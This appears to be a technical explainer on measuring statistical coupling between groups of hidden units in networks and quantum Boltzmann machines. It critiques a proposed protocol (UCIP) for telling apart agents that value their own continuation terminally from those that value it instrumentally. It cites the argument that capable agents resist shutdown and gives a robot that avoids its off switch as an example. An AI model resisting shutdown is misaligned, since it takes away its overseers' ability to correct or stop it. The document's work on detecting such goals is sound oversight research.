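# Measuring statistical coupling between groups of hidden units to interpret neural networks and agents

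## What is being measured, and why it might reveal structure or goals

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs using internal variables called hidden units, whose roles nobody assigns in advance. To interpret a trained network, researchers can examine these units one at a time, or divide them into groups and measure how much the groups depend on one another. Two groups are statistically coupled if the state of one carries information about the state of the other. Weak coupling suggests that the network has parts that work separately. Some researchers also propose that in an agent, a system that chooses actions over time, the strength of the coupling is evidence about the agent's goals.

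A partition divides the hidden units into groups, usually two, A and B. Every measure of coupling compares the state of all the units together with the separate states of A and B, to check whether the separate descriptions are enough to rebuild the whole.

### Two coins

Let A and B be two fair coins. Their joint distribution lists the probability of each of the four outcomes. If the coins don't affect each other, each outcome has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A joint distribution that equals the product of the distributions of its parts is factorised. Suppose instead that a hidden magnet makes the coins agree nine times in ten. Two heads and two tails then have probability 0.45 each, and the two mixed outcomes have probability 0.05 each. Each coin on its own is still fair, but the probability of two heads is 0.45 instead of the 0.25 we would get by multiplying the separate probabilities.

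Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ it is S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A certain outcome has entropy zero; a fair coin has ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Mutual information is the uncertainty of the parts minus the uncertainty of the whole:

I(A;B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB)

For the magnetised coins, this gives 0.693 + 0.693 − 1.018 = 0.368 nats. Coins tossed separately give zero, and coins that always agree give 0.693, because seeing one tells you how the other landed.

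The entropy of coin A is 0.693 nats in all of these cases, so it cannot by itself show whether A is linked to coin B. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) illustrates this with a digital camera. A sensor chip of one million two-state photodiodes has an enormous number of possible states, and therefore high entropy. But the photodiodes do not interact, so the camera would work just as well if someone cut the chip into a million pieces.

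### Density matrices

Some proposals replace the list of probabilities with a density matrix, which describes a quantum state. The smallest case is a single two-level unit, with values 0 and 1 and a 2×2 density matrix ρ. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of the two values. The off-diagonal entries measure how far the unit is in a superposition, a definite quantum state in which the value is indefinite. If they are zero, the unit behaves like an ordinary coin, fair or biased.

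Von Neumann entropy extends the coin formula to such matrices. It is S(ρ) = −Tr(ρ ln ρ), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and it equals the ordinary entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. Matrices with the same diagonal can therefore have different entropies. If the diagonal entries are both 0.5 and the other two are zero, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5 and the entropy is 0.693 nats. If all four entries are 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the entropy is zero, although measuring the unit's value would still give 0 or 1 with equal chance. A state with zero entropy is pure, as *Basic Concepts in Quantum Information* (2013) explains, and any other state is mixed.

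A thermal state is the state of a system in equilibrium at some temperature. Its density matrix is ρ = e^(−βH)/Z, where H, the Hamiltonian, is the matrix of energies, β is the inverse temperature, and Z scales the diagonal so that it sums to one. A simple Hamiltonian for a single unit has two terms, a bias a, which favours one value over the other, and a transverse field Γ, which supplies the off-diagonal entries. The two energy levels are ±√(a² + Γ²). With β = 1, Γ = 0.5 and no bias, the eigenvalues of ρ are 0.731 and 0.269, and the entropy is 0.582 nats. With a bias of 1, they are 0.903 and 0.097, and the entropy is 0.317 nats. The bias alone reduces the entropy by nearly half, without any coupling to another unit.

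Studying two groups requires deriving the state of each from their joint state. For two coins, summing the joint probabilities over every outcome of coin B gives the probabilities for coin A. The partial trace does the same for density matrices, ρ_A = Tr_B(ρ), and the entropy of ρ_A is called the reduced-state entropy. Mutual information has the same formula as before, with von Neumann entropies in place of the ordinary ones. *A Semiclassical Proof of Duality* (2021) notes that it gives the classical value when the matrices are diagonal. It is never negative, and *High dimension and symmetries in quantum information theory* (2016) adds that it is zero exactly when the joint state is the product of the states of its parts, which is the most important property here.

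A pair of quantum units can have less entropy than one of them alone, which is impossible for a pair of coins. This can happen when the pair's state is entangled, meaning that it is not a probabilistic mixture of factorised states. States that are such mixtures are called separable. The magnetised coins are separable, because drawing one of the four outcomes at random and laying the coins down accordingly reproduces their statistics. The standard entangled example is a pair of two-level units in a superposition of "both 0" and "both 1". The pair is in a pure state and has entropy zero, while each unit alone has entropy ln 2, a value derived in *Entanglement in Valence-Bond-Solid States* (2009).

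| State of A and B | Kind of state | S(A) | S(AB) | I(A;B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins tossed separately | factorised | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Fair coins that agree nine times in ten | separable, correlated | 0.693 | 1.018 | 0.368 |
| Fair coins that always agree | separable, correlated | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Superposition of "both 0" and "both 1" | entangled | 0.693 | 0 | 1.386 |

Physicists nevertheless use the S(A) column as their measure of entanglement. This is correct for pure states, because if the whole has no uncertainty, any uncertainty in a part must come from its entanglement with the rest. *Entanglement in Many-Body Systems* explains that for pure states of two parts, the reduced-state entropy is the only measure that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. For mixed states, which include every thermal state above absolute zero, the paper uses other measures,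 some of which require a search over every way of composing the mixture.

### The restricted Boltzmann machine

Much of the work on coupling uses a simple network called a Boltzmann machine. It assigns an energy E to every configuration of its units, and each configuration's probability is proportional to e^(−E), so low-energy configurations are more probable. Some units are visible and hold the data; the others are hidden. In the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), which Jia, Yi and colleagues credit to Smolensky in 1986 in *Quantum Neural Network States* (2018), connections run only between the visible and the hidden layer. The hidden units are therefore independent of each other once the visible units are fixed, as *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) explains, but hidden units that share visible partners can become correlated when the visible units vary. Mohammad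 Amin and colleagues introduced the quantum Boltzmann machine (QBM) in *Quantum Boltzmann Machine* (2016), with two-level quantum units, a transverse field and a thermal density matrix. A small QBM can run on an ordinary computer. If a QBM has no connections between hidden units, a fixed input again affects each hidden unit only through that unit's own bias, and *Training Quantum Boltzmann Machines with Coresets* (2023) gives the formula for this bias.

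### From coupling to goals

An agent may keep itself in operation because it values this for its own sake (terminal continuation) or as a means to some other goal (instrumental continuation). *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) expresses both as formulas. The terminal agent follows the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximises E[Σ γᵗ 1(aliveₜ)], the expected number of time steps at which it is alive, with later steps discounted by the factor γ. The instrumental agent maximises E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], the expected discounted sum of its rewards r, and values survival only because staying alive helps it collect them.

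An agent that values staying on for its own sake and one that stays on only to reach another goal can behave alike in most circumstances. Altman builds on an argument by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that a sufficiently capable agent will resist shutdown whatever its goal, because almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that is still running. For example, a warehouse robot that avoids its off switch may do so to keep running or to finish its deliveries. An observer would need an unusual situation to find out which, such as one where a second robot is ready to finish the round. This difficulty is a reason to examine the agent's internals as well as its behavior.

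The argument linking goals to coupling is informal. A terminal goal affects every choice, so it should also affect how the agent represents its position, nearby dangers and the time it has left. Internal variables that depend on the same goal will tend to vary together, and a partition will separate some of them from others, so the measured coupling should be high. An instrumental goal matters only where it is useful. The units that represent it could form a separate group, a "detachable instrument" in Altman's phrase, which one could remove with little effect on the rest.

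However, the instrumental agent also has a terminal goal, reward, which bears on all of its choices just as survival bears on all of the other agent's. By the same reasoning, its internal variables should be coupled too. The argument holds only if the extra coupling is in the part of the representation that concerns continuation, and a single number for the whole network does not isolate that part. Coupling also arises without any goal, for instance when two groups of units receive the same input. Altman does not claim to have derived the link. He calls the justification empirical because the measure is useful to the extent that it separates agents whose goals are already known.

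Finding structure is a more modest aim than finding goals, and it needs fewer assumptions. If two groups of units share almost no information over a wide range of inputs, the network's state is close to a pair of independent smaller states, whatever the network is for.

### Two lines of descent

The idea that coupling reveals organisation has one source in neuroscience. In *A measure for brain complexity* (1994), Tononi, Sporns and Edelman wanted to express how brain areas can be specialised and yet act together. They averaged the deviation from statistical independence over subsets of a system, from small to large. Their measure is high when small subsets are nearly independent and large ones are not, and low when all the components are either independent or completely dependent. Ten years later Tononi proposed Φ as a measure of consciousness. It rests on interventions, in which one replaces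 the activity of one part with noise and records how the other part responds. Altman sees a structural analogy between Φ and his own entropy, since both quantify resistance to decomposition into independent parts, but he does not adopt Tononi's theory of consciousness.

The other source is physics. *A Comment on Entropy and Area* credits Bombelli and colleagues, who had black holes in mind, with the first study of the entropy that remains when one ignores part of a quantum field. In *Entropy and Area*, Srednicki (1993) took a field in its ground state, traced out everything inside an imaginary sphere, and found an entropy proportional to the sphere's surface area, not its volume. He argued that the inside and the outside must have the same entropy, so it should depend only on what they share, which is the surface. Physicists later applied the method to chains and lattices of spins. They split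 the system into A and B, a choice that *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (2019) describes as arbitrary, and study how the entropy grows with the size of A. It stays at zero if no spins are entangled and grows with A's volume if every spin is entangled with every other.

Srednicki's argument depends on a pure ground state. If the state is not pure, the two sides can have different entropies, and part of the entropy may be thermal noise. Anyone who applies the physicists' measure to a neural network has to check whether this condition still holds.

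### Three meanings of "entangled"

Discussions of neural networks use the word "entangled" in at least three ways. In quantum physics, it means precisely that the joint state is not a mixture of factorised states, as defined above. In interpretability research, an entangled feature or unit is one that mixes several concepts, such as a unit that responds to both dogs and staircases. This describes what the unit represents, and the unit may still be statistically independent of every other unit in the network. People also use "entangled" loosely to mean correlated, and the magnetised coins are entangled in that sense.

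Altman's use of "entanglement" needs its own label. He describes the term as operational shorthand for the non-separability of the QBM's hidden thermal state, but explains the measurement as a test of how nearly that state factorises across a partition. These are different properties, since the state of the magnetised coins is separable but does not factorise.

Altman's Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol (UCIP) is the most explicit attempt so far to infer agents' goals from coupling. It trains a QBM on records of an agent's behaviour, divides the hidden units of the QBM (not the agent) into two halves, and computes the reduced-state entropy of one half, which Altman calls entanglement entropy. He hypothesizes that agents with terminal continuation produce higher entropy than agents with instrumental continuation, and reports such a gap for simulated agents whose objectives he knew by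 construction. He adds further criteria to guard against false alarms, and accepts that a gap of zero under controlled conditions would refute the framework. The experiment is quantum only in its mathematics, and Altman runs every computation on standard hardware. For the eight hidden units of his main experiment, the density matrix is 256 by 256.

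## Choosing the state and the partition

To measure the coupling between A and B, a researcher first has to decide which joint state to use. One trained network offers several, and some of them factorise whatever the network has learned, so that measuring them can only give zero. The usual candidates are these:

| Joint state | What varies in it | Factorised by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one input | nothing | yes |
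| Ordinary network, activations pooled over inputs | the input | no |
| RBM hidden units, one input | chance in each unit | yes |
| RBM hidden units, averaged over inputs | chance and the input | no, and they are usually dependent |
| QBM hidden units, visible units held at one input, no connections between hidden units | thermal and quantum uncertainty in each unit | yes |
| The same QBM with connections between hidden units | the same | no |
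| RBM read as a quantum wave function | visible units only | no |
| Classical data encoded as a pure quantum state | the data | no, and it depends on a choice of phases |

### Ordinary networks

In an ordinary feed-forward network, the input determines the value, or activation, of every unit. For a single input, A and B are therefore each in one state with probability 1, so their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions and the coupling is zero. To find any coupling, we have to run many inputs through the network and pool the activations. All the variation then comes from the inputs, so the result depends on the dataset as well as the network.

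Two units can vary together because one feeds the other or because something else drives both. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the covariance matrix and its inverse help to distinguish these cases. A zero in the covariance matrix means that two units are independent. A zero in the inverse means that they are independent given the values of all the other units, as *Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning* (2022) proves. If two units are linked only by a shared driver, and that driver is among the recorded units, their entry is zero in the inverse but not in the covariance matrix.

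### Restricted Boltzmann machines

The units of an RBM are random even when the input is fixed, so a single input gives a proper probability distribution. The energy of a configuration is

E(v,h) = −Σ aᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢWᵢⱼhⱼ

where v and h are the values of the visible and hidden units, a and b are their biases, and W holds the connection weights. No term contains two hidden units. If we fix v, the first sum is a constant and the rest is a sum with one term for each hidden unit. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the distribution of the hidden units is a product too. Each hidden unit is on with probability

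p(hⱼ = 1 | v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−bⱼ − Σᵢ Wᵢⱼvᵢ))

independently of the others. Training changes these probabilities but cannot make the units dependent. For a fixed input, the mutual information between any two groups of hidden units in any RBM is exactly zero.

Hidden units that are independent given the input can become dependent when we average over inputs. Take an RBM with one visible unit, which is equally often 0 and 1, and two hidden units, each of which is on with probability 0.1 when the visible unit is 0 and 0.9 when it is 1. (Weights of 4.394, hidden biases of −2.197 and a visible bias of −4.394 produce these numbers.) Given the input, the mutual information between the hidden units is zero. Averaged over inputs, both are on with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, both are off with the same probability, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.09. The separate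 entropies add up to 1.3863 nats and the joint entropy is 1.1645 nats, so the mutual information is about 0.222 nats, all of it due to the shared input.

*Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) describes how, in general, summing over one layer of an RBM creates effective couplings between the units of the other. In the example, a Boltzmann machine with only the two hidden units would need a direct connection of weight 3.03 to produce the same four probabilities. We therefore cannot tell from the pooled statistics whether the units are connected or merely receive the same input.

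They also depend on how often each input occurs. The mutual information falls from 0.222 to 0.063 nats if the visible unit is 1 nine times in ten, and to zero if the unit is always 1, even though the weights of the hidden units are the same in all three cases. Anyone comparing two agents this way has to check whether the agents met different situations, because that alone can produce a difference.

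The order of the steps also matters. Computing the mutual information for each input and then averaging gives zero for every RBM, whereas averaging the distributions first gives 0.222 nats here.

The hidden units of a Boltzmann machine can depend on each other at a fixed input only if its energy contains additional terms. In the generalised RBM of *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables* (2021), the hidden units have their own energy function and are independent given the visible units only if that function is a sum of single-unit terms. Connections within the hidden layer violate this condition, which is why *Restricted Boltzmann Machine and Deep Belief Network* (2021) limits its independence result to restricted machines.

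Connections between hidden layers also allow hidden units to be coupled at a single input, but they make the distribution much harder to compute. Kent, O'Rourke and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quantum Solved Deep Boltzmann Machines to Increase the Data Efficiency*, used deep Boltzmann machines with two hidden layers of 64 units to control an agent that defends a simulated computer network. They could not calculate the distribution exactly, so they drew samples of 100 states from a quantum annealer, a device that settles into low-energy configurations. A training episode took about an hour, compared with about five seconds for ordinary networks.

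### Quantum Boltzmann machines

The Hamiltonian in *Quantum Boltzmann Machine* is

H = −Σ Γₐσₐˣ − Σ bₐσₐᶻ − Σ wₐᵦσₐᶻσᵦᶻ

where the last sum runs over pairs of units. The matrix σₐᶻ reads the value of unit a, here +1 or −1, and σₐˣ flips it. The first term is the transverse field and the second is the bias, and both act on one unit at a time. Only the third term involves two units, so only the weights w can couple anything.

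Suppose that the hidden units have no connections to each other and that we hold the visible units at the values of one input. The bias of each hidden unit is then bᵢ + Σ wᵢᵥv, summed over the visible units. What remains is

H(v) = −Σ (Γᵢσᵢˣ + bᵢ(v)σᵢᶻ)

with one bracket for each hidden unit. Matrices that act on different units commute, which means that the order of multiplication makes no difference, and this allows the exponential to split into a product as it did for the RBM. The thermal state is one 2×2 density matrix per hidden unit, multiplied together. The transverse field makes each of these matrices quantum but cannot link one to another, however strong it is. Altman's Hamiltonian for UCIP has this form.

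Two hidden units with no bias, a transverse field of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 1 have zero mutual information if the weight w of their connection is 0, and 0.292 nats if w = 1. Without the transverse field, the mutual information at w = 1 would be 0.328 nats, so the quantum term weakens the statistical coupling in this case.

The input can be fixed in two ways. Clamping holds the visible units at given values and computes the thermal state of the rest. Conditioning computes the thermal state of all the units and keeps only the cases in which the visible units have those values. The two agree in a classical Boltzmann machine, but they can differ in a quantum Boltzmann machine (QBM), because the transverse field on the visible units does not commute with the operation that selects their values. Amin and colleagues compared the two methods by training a QBM with eight input and three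 output units. The results were similar at first but diverged as the transverse field grew during training, and the clamped distribution ended up fitting the data much worse than a classical machine did. Conditioning in a QBM can also leave hidden units statistically coupled even if no connection joins them, because the visible units were free to vary when the thermal state was computed.

### Wave functions and encoded data

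In physics, the entanglement of an RBM usually means the entanglement of a different state, a quantum wave function over a set of spins. The wave function gives each configuration of the spins a complex amplitude, whose squared magnitude is the configuration's probability. An RBM with complex weights can supply these amplitudes, with its visible units as the spins. The formula for the amplitudes sums over all values of the hidden units, so the resulting state does not include them. A and B are therefore groups of spins, and their entropy does not measure coupling in the hidden layer. However, because the state is pure, the reduced-state entropy correctly measures entanglement.

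Deng, Li and Das Sarma (2017) showed in *Quantum Entanglement in Neural Network States* that if each hidden unit connects only to spins within a distance R, the entropy of A is at most 2R ln 2 times the surface area of A. This is because only hidden units near the boundary connect to spins on both sides. For a chain of spins cut at one point, with R = 1, the limit is 1.386 nats however long the chain is. Long connections remove this limit. Deng and colleagues constructed a chain of N spins with about 3N/2 hidden units, each connected to just two spins. Any block of l spins in this chain, up to half its length, has entropy l ln 2, the largest possible value.

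Adding hidden units can reduce entanglement. When Deng and colleagues drew the weights at random, the average entropy peaked at about 0.7 hidden units per spin and fell beyond that. They explain that as the number of random factors grows, the amplitudes depend less on the configuration, which brings the state closer to a product state.

Amplitudes also have phases, which do not affect the probabilities of the configurations but can greatly affect the entanglement. In *Entanglement transitions from restricted Boltzmann machines*, Medina, Vasseur and Serbyn (2021) took an RBM wave function with only short connections, whose entropy obeys the surface limit, and gave every configuration an independent random phase. This made the entropy grow with the volume of A.

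This matters for anyone who wants to turn ordinary data into a quantum state. Kappen (2018), in *Learning quantum models from quantum or classical data*, proposed to encode a probability distribution q(s) as the amplitudes

ψ(s) = √q(s) · e^(iα(s))

with phases α(s) that the data do not determine. The density matrix built from them has rank one, which is another way of saying that the state is pure. Kappen's model has no hidden units, but one could use the pooled distribution of a network's hidden units as q.

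For the magnetised coins, which agree nine times in ten, encoding with all phases at zero raises the mutual information from 0.368 to 1.001 nats without any new data. Kappen proved that the encoded state never has less mutual information than the original distribution. He also conjectured that it always has at least twice as much, and found no exception in simulations of random distributions.

The phases can even make independent variables appear coupled. Two fair coins tossed separately have four amplitudes of 0.5. With equal phases, the encoded state factorises and the mutual information is zero. If we reverse the sign of one amplitude, say for two heads, the coins are still independent, but the encoded state is maximally entangled and its mutual information is 1.386 nats. Kappen set the phases to zero when he trained his models and left how best to choose them to future work. Anyone who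 uses the encoding to measure coupling should fix the phases before looking at the result and report how they chose them.

### Where to cut

After choosing a state that can show coupling, we have to decide which units go into A and which into B. Consider four binary hidden units. Units 1 and 2 always agree, units 3 and 4 always agree, and the two pairs are independent. The mutual information between A and B is zero if A contains units 1 and 2, but 1.386 nats if A contains units 1 and 3 in the same network, because each pair is then split between A and B.

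The simplest rule is to cut the list of hidden units in the middle, as Altman does in UCIP. This requires no extra computation, and the researcher cannot adjust the cut to suit the result. But the order of hidden units in an RBM is arbitrary. Swapping two units, together with their weights and biases, leaves the model's distribution over the data unchanged. Two training runs can therefore reach the same solution with the units in a different order and get different values from the fixed cut.

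Using every possible cut avoids this. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n units into two groups: 7 for four units, 127 for eight, and about 9 × 10¹⁸ for a layer of 64. In small networks we can compute the coupling across every cut, and in large ones we can estimate its average and spread from a random sample of cuts. The average does not depend on the order of the units, but it can hide structure. For the four units above, the average over the three equal splits is 0.924 nats, which does not show that the network consists of two independent pairs.

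We can find such a division by searching for the minimum-information partition, the cut across which the two sides share the least information. Tononi's Φ uses such a search. In the example, the search finds the two pairs and gives zero. However, it favours very unequal cuts. For classical binary units, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the smaller group, so a single unit shares at most 0.693 nats with the other seven, while two groups of four can share up to 2.773. Tononi corrects for this by dividing by the maximum entropy of the smaller side when he looks for the minimum. Even with this correction, a search will cut off a hidden unit that never switches on, because that unit has zero mutual information with everything else. The search will then give zero for a network whose other units may be tightly coupled, so we need to remove such units first. A search over noisy estimates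 also tends to pick cuts whose values are low by chance, so it is safer to choose the partition on one set of inputs and measure the coupling on another.

Physicists can choose a partition more easily because their spins have positions. In the chain studied by Deng and colleagues, a cut in the middle puts half the spins in A and separates two regions of space, with one boundary point between them. Separating odd- from even-numbered spins also puts half in A, but it creates a boundary between every pair of neighbours, so the surface limit hardly restricts the entropy. The hidden units of an RBM have no positions to guide the choice of partition.

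Other networks have built-in divisions. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, contains attention heads, which are components that collect information from other positions in a text. Each head has its own weights and adds its output to a vector shared by the whole network. Treating each head as a group gives a partition with a meaning independent of the measurement. However, training may spread one function over several heads or combine several functions in one head, in which case the partition doesn't separate the functions. Head 5 in one training run also may not correspond to head 5 in the next.

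The most relevant partition for a hypothesis about goals would separate the units that represent continuation from the rest. This requires first finding those units by a method other than measuring the coupling.

### Rotating the basis

All of these partitions assume that individual units are the right things to sort into groups. But the same activations can be written in other coordinates. Let x₁ and x₂ be two independent Gaussian variables with variances 9 and 1, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

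y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2  and  y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Each new variable has variance 5, and their covariance is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, so their correlation is 0.8. The mutual information of two Gaussian variables with correlation r is −½ ln(1 − r²), which is 0.511 nats here, up from zero before the rotation. Rotating y₁ and y₂ back removes the correlation, and any two correlated Gaussian variables have a rotation that makes them independent. Rotation makes no difference only if the original variables are independent with equal variances.

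The rotation changes the result because it mixes a variable from A with one from B. Rotating only the variables within A doesn't change the mutual information between A and B. The same is true of a quantum state if we compute the mutual information from the density matrices, but not if we compute it from measurements of individual units. In Kappen's example, the measurements of two units have 0.241 nats of mutual information in the usual basis. When each unit is measured in a suitably rotated basis, they have 0.455 nats, although the state is the same and nothing has been mixed across the cut.

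Individual units are a justified basis if the network treats them separately. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to each unit, which replaces negative values with zero, so the activations (1, −1) become (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees as above, we get (0, 1.414), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The network would compute something different if it applied ReLU in the rotated coordinates, which justifies using its original units as the basis. The hidden units of an RBM are also a justified basis, because each takes only the values 0 and 1 and has its own term in the energy once the input is fixed.

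The components of a transformer mostly read from and write to its shared vector through weight matrices, so we could rotate the vector and adjust these matrices without changing the network's outputs. The rotation would, however, usually change the mutual information between the first and second halves of the vector's coordinates. Training methods that adjust the step size separately for each coordinate may still give the coordinates some significance, but one would have to show this for the network in question. Without such evidence, it is better to compare the outputs of whole heads or layers, which stay distinct under any rotation of the vector they share.

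## Choosing a measure that responds to coupling

After choosing a state and a partition, a researcher needs a formula that turns them into a number. The main thing to check is when the formula gives zero. If it can be large for two groups that share no information, or zero for two groups that share a lot, it does not measure their coupling, although it may measure something else of interest.

### Entropy, mutual information and negativity

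The reduced-state entropy S(A) is zero exactly when group A on its own is in a pure state. For ordinary bits, this means that A always has the same value. Such a group cannot share information with anything, so S(A) = 0 rules out coupling, but a positive S(A) does not establish coupling because A may just be noisy.

Mutual information, S(A) + S(B) − S(AB), is zero exactly when the joint state is factorised. If A and B have equal entropies, we can rearrange its formula to show what the reduced-state entropy contains:

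S(A) = ½ I(A;B) + ½ S(AB)

The first term measures coupling, and the second measures the uncertainty of the whole system, its joint entropy. In a pure joint state the second term is zero, so S(A) is half the mutual information, and both are above zero only if the state is entangled. In a mixed state, S(A) can stay the same while the coupling grows, if the joint entropy falls by the same amount.

Mutual information does not distinguish entanglement from ordinary correlation. For example, the magnetised coins have 0.368 nats of mutual information but are not entangled. A common test for entanglement in mixed states is negativity. Each row and column of the joint density matrix corresponds to a value of A and a value of B. Exchanging A's value in the row with A's value in the column, while leaving B's values unchanged, gives the partial transpose. The negativity N is the sum of the absolute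 values of the partial transpose's negative eigenvalues.

If the state is factorised, this operation only transposes A's own density matrix, and the result is still a valid density matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The same is true of any mixture of factorised states, so every separable state has N = 0. For a pair of two-level units, N = 0 also implies that the state is separable, but in larger groups some entangled states have zero negativity, as Bakshi, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *High-Temperature Gibbs States are Unentangled and Efficiently Preparable*. A positive value therefore proves entanglement, but zero is inconclusive unless the system is very small.

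### A maximally entangled pair with noise

The Werner state shows how far these three measures can diverge. It is a mixture of a maximally entangled pair, with weight p, and pure noise, with weight 1 − p:

ρ = p |Φ⟩⟨Φ| + (1 − p) 𝟙/4

Here Φ is the superposition of "both 0" and "both 1", and 𝟙/4 is the density matrix of two fair coins tossed separately. ρ has one eigenvalue of (1 + 3p)/4 and three of (1 − p)/4, which give the joint entropy. The only nonzero off-diagonal entries of ρ equal p/2 and link "both 0" with "both 1". The partial transpose moves them to link the two outcomes with one 0 and one 1, and the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is (1 − p)/4 − p/2 = (1 − 3p)/4. This is negative only if p is above 1/3, so entanglement begins there.

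| p | S(A) | S(AB) | I(A;B) | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.693 | 1.332 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.693 | 1.242 | 0.144 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.074 | 0.313 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.693 | 0.588 | 0.799 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.5 |

Each unit alone is equally likely to be in either state whatever the value of p, so the reduced-state entropy is the same for pure noise as for maximal entanglement. Mutual information, by contrast, rises as soon as p is above zero. When p is between 0 and 1/3, the units are correlated but not entangled.

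No threshold on mutual information can separate entangled from separable states either. The pair at p = 0.5 is entangled but has only 0.313 nats of mutual information, less than the magnetised coins, which are not entangled.

### Thermal states

The thermal state of a QBM's hidden units is mixed, so the reduced-state entropy that UCIP relies on includes the ½ S(AB) term. Two hidden units with no bias and a transverse field of 0.5 show how large the effect can be:

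| Connection weight w | Inverse temperature β | S(A) | I(A;B) | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.582 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.624 | 0.292 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.570 | 0.479 | 0.090 |

Connecting the units raises the mutual information by 0.292 nats but the reduced-state entropy, S(A), by only 0.042 nats. Cooling the connected pair increases both the mutual information and the negativity, but lowers S(A) below its value for the unconnected pair. Ranking the three cases by S(A) would therefore put the most strongly coupled pair last.

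The pair in the second row is coupled but not entangled, even though it has a transverse field and a quantum Hamiltonian. As we cool it, entanglement appears only once the inverse temperature reaches about 1.16.

Bakshi and colleagues proved that this happens in large systems too. Their theorem covers Hamiltonians that are sums of terms, each a product of the matrices σˣ, σʸ and σᶻ on a few two-level units, with a coefficient between −1 and 1. If each term acts on at most K units and overlaps with at most d other terms, the thermal state is separable whenever

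β < 1/(100 d K)

Bakshi and colleagues call this the "sudden death" of entanglement, because entanglement is exactly zero above a finite temperature. Mutual information instead fades gradually as the temperature rises. Every thermal state was already known to become separable if it is hot enough, but the temperature required by the older argument grew exponentially with the number of units. The new bound does not depend on the number of units if each unit has a limited number of connections.

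We can put a QBM's Hamiltonian in the required form by dividing it by its largest coefficient and multiplying β by the same number. A sufficiently hot QBM is therefore separable, even if its hidden units are connected and correlated. Its reduced-state entropy is close to the maximum of ln 2 per unit in A, so a high value in this case reflects the high temperature.

However, the bound is too strict to show whether a QBM's state is separable at ordinary settings. For the pair in the table, d and K are both 2, so the theorem guarantees separability only for β below 0.0025, but the state is separable up to about 1.16. With eight hidden units, all connected to each other and each with a bias and a transverse field, d is 16 and the guarantee holds only for β below 1/3200. At β = 1 the theorem does not apply to such a machine, so one has to examine its density matrix directly.

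The limit on the coefficients also applies to terms that act on a single unit. Bakshi and colleagues cite a result by Kuwahara and Hatano that two weakly interacting units can still be entangled if the fields on them are strong enough. This could matter in a trained QBM, because holding the visible units at an input adds to the biases of the hidden units. If the hidden units have no connections to each other, their state at a fixed input always factorises, so the limit isn't needed.

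### More than two units

Mutual information compares two groups. Total correlation extends it to any number of units:

C = Σ S(Xᵢ) − S(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Total correlation is zero exactly when all of the units are independent of each other, and with two units it is the same as mutual information. For a network divided into A and B, it equals the total correlation inside A, plus that inside B, plus I(A;B). It can therefore be high even if A and B are independent of each other.

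Williams and Beer (2010) object in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* that total correlation measures the amount of dependence but not how it is distributed. For example, the four hidden units from the previous section, which form two independent pairs, have a total correlation of 1.386 nats. A group in which three units always agree and the fourth is independent has the same total correlation.

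O-information describes one aspect of this structure. Write S(X) for the joint entropy and S(X₋ᵢ) for the joint entropy of all units except the i-th. Then

Ω = (n − 2) S(X) + Σ [S(Xᵢ) − S(X₋ᵢ)]

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. Three fair coins that always agree have Ω = +0.693, because each carries the same information. If two fair coins are independent and a third unit is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree, then Ω = −0.693. Any two of these three units are independent, but together they determine the third.

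O-information (Ω) is zero whenever redundancy and synergy balance, even if the units are coupled. For example, a network made of the redundant triple and the synergistic triple side by side has Ω = 0 but a total correlation of 2.079 nats. For two units, Ω is always zero, however strongly they are coupled. O-information is therefore useful for characterising coupling that another measure has already found.

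### Measures of integrated information

The measures so far describe the units at one moment. In a recurrent network, or in an agent that acts over time, we can also measure whether the current state of A helps to predict the next state of B. Several measures inspired by Tononi's Φ compare how well the whole system's current state predicts its next state with how well each part's current state predicts its own. They require states in a meaningful time order, so they do not apply to activations pooled over unrelated inputs.

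In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compared six such measures on the same small systems. The simplest system has two nodes. At each step, each node's new value is 0.4 times the sum of both current values, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The noise in the two nodes has correlation c, as if part of it came from a common source. Changing c does not change how strongly the nodes influence each other.

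Let A and B be the current states of the two nodes, A′ and B′ their next states, and X and X′ the current and next states of the pair. Four of the six measures have simple formulas here, and the table compares their values with ordinary mutual information.

| Measure | Formula | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information at one time | I(A;B) | 0.125 | 1.309 |
| Time-delayed mutual information | I(X;X′) | 0.511 | 0.511 |
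| Whole-minus-sum Φ | I(X;X′) − I(A;A′) − I(B;B′) | 0.086 | −0.447 |
| Stochastic interaction | whole-minus-sum Φ + I(A;B) | 0.211 | 0.861 |
| Integrated synergy ψ | I(X;X′) − the larger of I(A;X′) and I(B;X′) | 0.193 | 0.016 |
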